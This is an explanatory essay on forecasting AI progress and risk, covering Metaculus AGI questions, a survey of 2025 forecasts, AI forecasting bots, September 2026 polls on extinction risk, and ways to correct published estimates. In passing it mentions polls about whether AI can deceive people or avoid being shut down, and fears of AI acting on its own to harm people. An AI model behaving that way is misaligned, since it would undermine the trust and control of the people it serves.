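Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for the easier question moved 16 months later. The passage of time could explain this shift without any growing doubt about AI. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that a system would meet the criteria by 28 December 2025. Once that date passed without one, forecasters had to move that probability to later dates. A forecaster who learned nothing else would put the new median at the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway from 25% to 100%. The old forecast reached 50% in May 2027 and 75% in May 2030, so the new median would be in 2028, close to what Metaculus showed in July 2026.

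The harder question's median moved earlier during the same months, which also suggests that forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI in general. By October 2026 the easier question's median had moved earlier by almost a year and the harder question's by about two years. The range is still wide, with the middle half of the forecast for the harder question running from March 2028 to October 2036.

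The forecast changed much more early on. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026. One missed median is little evidence of a bad forecast, since the event should come after the median about half the time.

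### When the criteria and the headline differ

Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters need to agree on what counts. But readers usually see only the title. Metaculus originally titled the easier question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, although its criteria set a fairly low bar for AGI.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that AI had met all of the four criteria except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he is right about each, three different models don't satisfy the question, because it requires one system to meet all four criteria.

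The criteria could put the official date long after most people would say that AGI exists. Someone has to run the tests, and companies have little reason to train their best model on a video game from 1984. A judge could also identify a chatbot, however intelligent, by asking for something its maker forbids it to provide. The date could also come too early, if a company builds a system that passes the listed tests but does other work too poorly to be what readers mean by AGI. Requiring a single system to pass all four tests makes this less likely, since a model that can do four such different things can probably do many others.

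September 2027 is therefore a forecast of when someone will demonstrate four particular abilities in one system. Before using it as a date for AGI, a reader has to decide how closely those abilities match the kind of AI they care about.

Metaculus also asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 forecasters give a median of 1%. No forecaster would survive extinction to receive a score, so the scoring rewards only low answers. The median also doesn't show whether some forecasters gave much higher probabilities.

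### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but AI Digest ran a survey about events due within a year (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so some respondents had better information than others. The combined forecast was the median of the respondents' individual medians.

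Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Measure | Before o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
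| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with the largest error on Cybench. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own forecast.

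A larger crowd would not have fixed the revenue error. The survey gave everyone the same starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains only a small part of the error. Most of it came from respondents underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8 times.

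The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

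The respondents were not typical AI researchers. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and X, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading would put AI roughly on track for 2030, because this group was about right on benchmarks. But it also reports that people with later dates forecast 2025 about as accurately. The benchmark results therefore don't favour 2030 over a later date, since people can expect the same test scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

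Individual forecasters erred in the same way as the combined forecast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and had greatly underestimated revenue. Giving the best forecasters more weight won't remove an error they share with the rest.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast better than most of the public, but they did worse than the best people in live tests up to May 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews 11 analyses by Metaculus. In four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of the best bots faced a team of Metaculus "Pros", forecasters with excellent records. The bots scored below the Pros every time, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points per question, though the 8.9-point gap could have been due to chance. By May 2026 the best individual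 bots were close to the community prediction but still behind the Pros.

In the site's spring 2026 tournament, a bot using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but many entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, in the lower half.

ForecastBench, the test on which the LEAP panel predicted AI would win, has produced similar results. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. If the trend continues in a straight line, AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The same extrapolation for Metaculus, which uses different questions, gives June 2027. Many of ForecastBench's longer-range questions are still open, according to Good Judgment.

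Some researchers have claimed that AI already matches superforecasters, usually after testing it on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have seen those answers in its training data or find them in a search, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In one such test on 177 Metaculus questions, the AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to correct for past calibration errors, and they didn't adjust the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the AI scored 0.0999.

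Even a very accurate AI adds little to a human forecast if it makes the same mistakes as the human. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include published human forecasts, and they search the same news. If five models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the models are worth about 1.2 independent opinions by the formula above. Bot builders try to reduce the correlation by combining models from different companies, and some add xAI's Grok because its errors differ more from the others'.

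Human forecasts may also be growing less independent. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%, and some of the Pros use language models too. Metaculus can exclude bots from its community prediction, but it can't remove a chatbot's influence on people who consulted one before answering.

For ordinary questions, we can test whether an AI forecast adds anything by averaging it with the crowd's and checking whether the score improves. We can't yet do this for the arrival of AGI or the risk of extinction. A chatbot that gives a 5% chance of extinction may mostly be repeating the surveys and arguments it has read. Until there is evidence otherwise, treating its answer as another expert opinion probably counts some of the same people twice.

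## What opinion polls can and cannot show about AI risk

Pollsters try to represent the whole adult population, while surveys of researchers and forecasters do not. But poll respondents answer quickly, usually by picking a phrase from a short list, and nobody pays them to be accurate. In September 2026 several pollsters found that most people in rich Western countries were worried about what AI might do to humanity. Such results are weak evidence about how likely harm is, but better evidence about how much risk people will accept and which policies are politically possible.

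### The polls of September 2026

Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people for the news outlet Politico in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain. Days earlier, current and former staff of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI might kill everyone.

According to Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers of the 2,064 American respondents.

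| Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Lower risk, no risk or no opinion (the remainder) | 37% |

Public First also asked people whether AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. In the United States, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know.

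The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points in each country, but it is larger for smaller groups. Among Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% supported continuing, a gap too small to show which side was ahead. The margin doesn't account for misunderstood questions or for bias in who joins online panels.

YouGov polled 2,051 American adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Americans were hopeful about AI's contribution to science and concerned about jobs, and they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

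### What people mean by "moderate risk"

Readers can't convert "moderate risk" into a probability, because respondents may mean different things by it. One person may call a 1% chance of extinction moderate because the outcome would be so terrible, while another may call 20% moderate because it is well below even odds. The answers also gave no time frame, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next decade and another of the next thousand years. Someone with no firm view may have picked "moderate" because it sounded like a safe middle answer.

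The median American in the poll answered "moderate", so how the public compares with experts depends heavily on what probability that word meant. If it meant 1%, the public's median would be fairly close to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. If it meant 10%, the public's median would equal the AI researchers' 2024 median for extinction or disempowerment.

Headlines also depend on where the writer divides the answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* counts everyone who answered "moderate" or higher. Only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certainly", so it would be equally accurate to report that 63% answered "moderate" or lower, or had no opinion.

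Other polls have worded the question differently. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* found that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters said in May and June 2026 that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be concerned that something could happen without thinking it likely.

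Majorities gave similar answers before most of the recent progress in AI. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% thought AI could threaten civilization. The wording differed from Politico's, so we can't tell from the two results whether opinion has changed. But a figure of about 60% in 2026 is not by itself evidence that people have become more alarmed.

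Asking for numbers, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with the members of the public on its LEAP panel, avoids some of these problems, but it takes longer and requires respondents who are willing to think about probabilities.

### How wording and order change the answers

Support for slowing AI down also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked about the pace of development. The table compares the questions in these three polls with Politico's and Quinnipiac's.

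| Poll | Choice offered to Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two faster options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | Is development too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
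| Fox News (voters) | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

Quinnipiac let respondents choose a slowdown, and only 30% chose to stop. Politico offered no such middle option, and 48% chose a pause. Many of those 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if they could, which fits what CBS News found. Fox News offered "careful" development, which few people would reject, and almost everyone picked a side. A politician could use these polls to claim public support of anywhere from 30% to 80%.

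Support can also rise when the question explains what a pause is for. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed law to pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules, and to ban "superintelligent" AI. More than two thirds supported it. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two thirds said advanced AI should not be developed until it was proven safe. Someone who dislikes a pause may still think that a product should be safe before anyone builds it.

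These comparisons can't show exactly how much the wording mattered, because the polls also sampled different people at different times. A pollster could measure the effect by randomizing the wording, as AI Impacts does, and asking half of a sample about a "pause" and the other half about a "slowdown".

The order of the answers can matter too, because some people choose the first one that seems acceptable. In a September 2025 poll, AP-NORC (2025) reversed the answers to a question about the direction of the country for half of its sample. This balances the effect across the sample, but it doesn't correct for the order of the questions. Someone who has just answered a question about human extinction may be more willing to support a pause than someone who has just answered one about new medicines.

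Some pollsters ask people whether they agree with a statement, and the same person may agree both that AI will do harm and that it will do good. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people rated both statements, at least 21% agreed with both. They may well be right, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome, but a report that quoted only one figure would mislead its readers.

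### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave an argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

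Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table extends the example to larger groups and to voters who do worse than chance.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
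|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. It doesn't apply to Politico's poll because no fact about the world could make "moderate risk" correct or incorrect. If the question did have a correct answer, a majority of 2,064 independent people who were each right just 55% of the time would almost never be wrong.

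A clearer question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, would still not meet the other conditions. Nobody knows whether the public does better than chance on questions like this. The Future of Life Institute found that just under half of Americans correctly assessed whether AI can deceive people, and fewer correctly assessed whether it can avoid being shut down. We have no particular reason to expect people who are mistaken about what current systems can do to be right about the long-term danger, though they may be.

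Independence fails more clearly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Suppose that news coverage points towards the truth 60% of the time. When it does, each person has an 80% chance of answering correctly, and when it doesn't, they have a 30% chance. Each person is then right

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%

of the time, as in the first example. But a large majority will now be right almost whenever the coverage is right, and wrong almost whenever it is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time whether the pollster asks 101 people or 2,000. This is the same limit that correlated errors place on an average of forecasts.

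If respondents have mostly absorbed the warnings of AI researchers, the poll adds little to the warnings themselves.

Party politics can also change many people's answers at once. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. Both groups had seen the same technology develop, so at least one was probably responding to something other than the technology.

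### Why people use AI and still want a pause

Many people who worry about AI also use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, while only 17% expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years. According to Rutgers University, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it.

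People can support a pause on more powerful AI models and still use chatbots without being hypocritical or confused. A pause would leave them with the models they already use, and Politico's question described present AI as advanced enough. One person who gives up a chatbot also loses something useful without making anyone noticeably safer. For the same reason, a driver can support stricter limits on car exhaust and still drive to work.

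Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, explained the Politico results differently. Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026), a Romanian account of the poll, quotes him as calling them a typical "tech panic". He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. He thought most people had heard frightening stories about AI's future but had not yet felt its benefits, and that their fear would ease as they gained experience with it.

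Spain had a lower share of worried people than the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France, as Chilson's explanation would predict. But Germany did too, even though at least a third of people there rarely used AI. Experience has not calmed Americans so far. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University reported that their use of AI was rising while their views of it were getting worse. And someone who finds a chatbot helpful for writing letters has learned very little about whether a much more powerful system would be safe.

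### How much risk people will accept

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its probability, what people would gain, and how much they mind the possible loss. Dima quotes Didier Coeurnelle, a campaigner for a pause, who said that nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding. He took the one in ten from an Anthropic employee's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The comparison is a good reason to reject a risk of that size, but it does not show that the estimate is correct.

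Most polls mix people's estimates of the risk with their judgements about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose Ana thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and would accept up to 5% in return for its benefits. Ben thinks the chance is only 0.1% but would accept no more than 0.01%. Both tell the pollster that they want a pause, so they are counted as holding the same view. But if they learned that the real chance was 1%, Ana would want development to continue and Ben would still want a pause.

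The same problem affects comparisons between experts and the public. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of both groups, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts may know more about what AI will do. They may also care more about scientific progress than about jobs, or expect to benefit personally. The percentages can't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

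Questions about trade-offs are more informative. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% of Politico's respondents said they would put safety first even if their country fell behind in AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Neither question specified how far behind the country might fall or how long the delay would be.

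*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a more detailed test from spring 2024, in which respondents in 11 countries considered different scenarios for AI at work. They were most likely to want strict rules when AI cost jobs without bringing firms any extra profit, and much less likely when it also created new jobs. Acceptance therefore depended on who gained and who lost. A pollster could study attitudes to catastrophic risk in a similar way by telling randomly assigned groups to assume a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of disaster, describing the same benefits to each, and asking whether development should continue.

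For some of these questions, the public is a better source than experts. People know their own work and what losing it would mean to them. In several Western countries, YouGov found that 67% to 80% of workers were not worried about AI's effect on their current job, although 45% to 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Both views can be right if a minority of workers suffer most of the losses. People judge their own jobs from what they see every day, but probably rely more on the news when judging the whole economy.

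Most members of the public also have no money or career invested in AI companies, though they have other interests. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. That concern might bias his estimate of how dangerous AI is, but it is still a good reason for him to want slower development, and a poll about acceptable risk should count it.

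People also have a claim to decide which risks they bear. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* made this argument in 2023, when 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. It said the government's job was to protect the interests of voters, not those of unelected technology executives. This argument doesn't require the public to be good at forecasting. Patients may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows the odds better, but they need to hear the odds first.

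However, a national majority can't consent for everyone, and an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say. Views elsewhere may also differ from those in Politico's six countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Gallup asked about feelings in general, so the results don't show whether people in those countries would accept a risk of extinction.

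### What polls show about politics

A politician deciding whether to support a pause needs to know how many voters agree and how much they care. Jain found that only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did put AI in their top two. So roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

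These voters may think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician could prevent it. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Others may have called extinction "likely" without believing it firmly enough to affect their vote, which is another reason not to treat the 27% as a forecast.

People seem to give AI more importance when asked about the years ahead. In a June 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, a larger share than chose immigration (GZERO Media, 2026).

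Warnings about extinction may not move voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there was little strong evidence that such warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and that this was partly because people avoid reminders of death. The Reuters/Ipsos figures from September 2026 don't clearly contradict this. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% after the new warnings, a change small enough to be due to chance.

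Support for rules is broader than support for a pause. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, even though the parties had reversed positions on whether to trust it. Elected officials can still ignore majorities of that size. The Straits Times noted that Trump favoured fast development and that the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so Congress had little chance of acting quickly.

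## When to correct an estimate before using it

People often adjust a published forecast before relying on it. They may move a survey's date for AGI earlier because forecasters have underestimated AI before, or raise a very low estimate of extinction risk because the reasoning behind it could be wrong. A correction can improve an estimate, but it can also replace the forecast with the reader's own opinion while still crediting it to the original source. Whether it helps depends on the evidence for its direction and size.

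### When forecasters have been wrong before

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each test. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first-year forecasts with the results.

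| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast, but AI reached 50.3% in 2022. The error looked worse because that result came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could give, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile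 of the group's forecast for 2026.

The second year suggests caution before treating these results as a reason to raise every forecast of AI progress. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 after seeing the first results. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. The MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU, but not on MATH. Raising Steinhardt's second MATH forecast by 38 points, the amount by which Hypermind had missed the first time, would have produced a prediction above 100%.

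AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done 10 of them by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine implied by the researchers' median answers. He then checked whether shifting all the predicted dates would have improved the forecasts.

| Time the researchers expected each task to take | Brier score |
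|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As they answered | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

No shift Levermore tried improved the forecasts' score. AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. They gave AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and it did so in less than seven. They also gave it an even chance of beating people at the game *Angry Birds* within four years, and by Levermore's count it still hadn't. A single correction for "AI progress" would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others.

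Levermore concluded that the researchers did fairly well, but their score of 0.21 is not impressive. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would have scored about the same, though nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore also called his judgements somewhat subjective and thought the true number of achieved tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

His grading stopped just before the release of GPT-4. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the version he posted on LessWrong, he declined to revise the grades because that would break his own criteria. Only eight tasks had then reached the date by which the researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do them. By late 2026, 28 tasks had reached that date, so grading them again would be a much better test.

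### One surprise counted several times

Much of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Forecasters underestimated progress on both in Steinhardt's contest, and experts and superforecasters did so again in the 2022 tournament. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics set the record on MATH. Anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was therefore likely to be wrong about both benchmarks.

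Suppose forecasters give each of four tests a 10% chance of ending above a certain score, and all four do. If the tests are independent, the chance of this is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the forecasters almost certainly have a bias that needs correcting. If a single language model produced all four results, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10, and good forecasters will be wrong in this way fairly often. The real figure for AI tests is between the two. The LEAP panel's low forecast for a programming test adds some evidence of bias, because it came years later and concerned a newer model.

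Forecasts in other areas have been too optimistic about AI. In the late 2010s, several companies promised driverless taxis within a few years, but in late 2024 they still made up a tiny share of American ride-hailing trips. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes a similar shortfall for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Agents improved greatly at research and coding, but consumers took little interest in AI web browsers, and a shopping feature that OpenAI tried with Walmart did poorly.

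People who expect rapid progress have also overestimated it. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many kinds of mental work by 2027. Observer reports that in February 2026 its writers judged progress to be about two thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Three of the project's staff did well overall in the survey of forecasts for 2025, but the project notes that each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a benchmark where they expected too much progress.

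By November 2026, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had changed his mind again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen in 2027 after all. Nobody yet knows which of his dates is closer. A reader who in February had moved other people's dates back because *AI 2027* was behind schedule would, nine months later, have had an argument for moving them forward.

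A correction for past errors is most convincing when the same kind of forecaster made those errors on the same kind of question. Developers of AI forecasting systems can meet this standard because their systems answer hundreds of questions that resolve quickly. They can measure how overconfident a system has been and, as *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends, adjust every later answer by a fixed rule. For AGI, as Sarma and colleagues point out, experts have no track record of prediction, so there are no past errors from which to calculate a correction.

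### Moving an estimate before the evidence arrives

Someone who expects to become more worried when the next AI model comes out might ask why they aren't more worried now. By the rules of probability, today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI risk in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

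0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Carlsmith worries that such a person will say 10% today because GPT-6 still feels abstract, then be shocked when it arrives and works as they expected. He thought he had made this mistake himself in an earlier report, where he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. This implied a risk of about 8% (5/65) if it did exist. When he imagined facing billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, so he decided 5% was too low.

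The rule allows some changes of mind to be predictable. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. They can't raise it in advance, because there is also a 20% chance that a sign will reduce it to zero. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely to arrive and unlikely to be disastrous can expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches.

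The rule also limits how likely forecasters should think they are to become much more worried. Someone whose estimate is 1% can't give more than a 10% chance to later reaching 10%, because a 10% chance of that already contributes the full 1% to today's estimate. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 38% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 7.6% chance of ever reaching 5%. If they think either is more likely, their current estimate should be higher than 0.38%.

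All of this assumes people trust their later judgement. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have more evidence, and accepts that he must trust that self equally if it turns out to be less afraid. Readers who expect to react to a series of frightening headlines should consider whether those headlines would contain new information.

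This rule applies to one person's beliefs, not to the median of a survey. AI Impacts' combined date for HLMI has moved earlier in each of the last two rounds, but that doesn't justify moving it earlier now in anticipation of the next round. Different people answer each round, so a predictable change in the date doesn't mean that any respondent failed to adjust their own forecast in advance.

The median can move predictably even if the same people answer and each of them follows the rule. Suppose three people put a risk at 4%, 5% and 10%. A test next year is equally likely to come out well or badly. The first person will move to 0% if it goes well and 8% if it goes badly, and the other two think the test is irrelevant. Nobody expects their own estimate to change on average. But the median will stay at 5% if the test goes well and rise to 8% if it goes badly, so everyone can expect it to rise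 to an average of 6.5%.

A reader can still learn from the trend across a survey's rounds. If they are fairly sure that the next round will persuade them to raise their probability of HLMI by 2040, they should raise it now. The adjusted probability is then the reader's own forecast rather than the survey's.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that very low estimates of catastrophic risk need a correction for human error. Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound, so the probability someone should act on is

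(chance the argument is sound × probability if it is) + (chance it is flawed × probability if it is)

If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

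An argument can be wrong because of a flaw in its theory, model or calculations, and serious flaws aren't rare. Medical journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers, but one analysis estimated the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

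Ord and colleagues also examined the safety case for RHIC, an American particle collider. One influential analysis put the risk that it would create a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, but the argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The researchers' own estimate, which allowed for this, was below one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw therefore doesn't always raise the risk estimate, though Ord and colleagues warned that the new argument could be flawed too.

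The same formula works for AI risk. Suppose a reader thinks the reasoning behind the superforecasters' 0.38% is 90% likely to be sound. If it isn't, they would fall back on 5%, the AI researchers' 2023 median for extinction or disempowerment. Their corrected estimate is

0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.842%

or about 0.84%. The fallback supplies 0.5 of those 0.84 percentage points, even though the reader thinks it is only 10% likely to be needed. The table shows the result for other choices.

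| Fallback | Reasoning 99% likely to be sound | 90% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.38% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.39% | 0.44% | 0.69% |
| 5% | 0.43% | 0.84% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 0.58% | 2.3% | 10% |

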